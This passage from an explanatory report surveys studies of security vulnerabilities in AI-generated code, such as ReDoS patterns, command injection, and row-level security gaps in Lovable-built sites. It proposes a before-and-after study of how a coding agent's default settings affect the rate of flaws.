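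The most common problem was a text-matching pattern that takes extremely long on certain inputs, which lets an attacker stall a program. Others were unsafe database and system commands, which good defaults would prevent. If maintainers had run the same scanner on every proposed change, they would have seen all 853 problems before merging, but they would also have had to work out which ones an attacker could exploit.

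*Debt Behind the AI Boom* describes a command injection risk that Copilot introduced into hysteria2, an open-source project, and later helped remove. In the meantime, anyone running a version with the flaw was vulnerable if the risky code was reachable.

In the contest that Finifter and Wagner studied, the human reviewer found 78% of the known vulnerabilities. But that reviewer was looking for flaws in nine small sites and had time to read them. Maintainers who face thousands of lines of code from an agent probably catch a much smaller share.

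### No before-and-after measurement

None of these studies links a change in an AI assistant's defaults to fewer vulnerabilities after release. The Vibe Security Radar connects a flaw to a tool, but not to the tool's default behavior when it wrote the code. The pull-request studies cover proposed code, not released code. Android's falling number of memory errors is the closest parallel, but the default in that case belongs to a programming language.

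A before-and-after comparison of Lovable sites could help fill the gap. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* reports that Lovable and similar services have improved their default settings since the disclosure. It also reports that incorrect or incomplete row-level security is still the most common vulnerability in Pluto's scans of projects built with such tools, because developers misapply or override the rules even where they are on by default. Pluto sells security products and gives no rate, and a flaw can become much rarer and still be the most common. Palmer's 10.3% is the share of sites that exposed data before the change. Someone could run the same script on sites built since then and compare the results.

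A study of a coding agent would need more care, because the amount of code, the model and the number of people looking for flaws all change at once. Suppose a vendor makes its agent add hostname checks from a known date. Researchers could compare the rate of missing hostname checks per signed commit by the agent before and after that date, and do the same for a type of flaw that the update didn't address. If only missing hostname checks became rarer, the new default would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to allow as much time for flaws to be found in the newer code as in the older code, so they would have results a year or more after the update.
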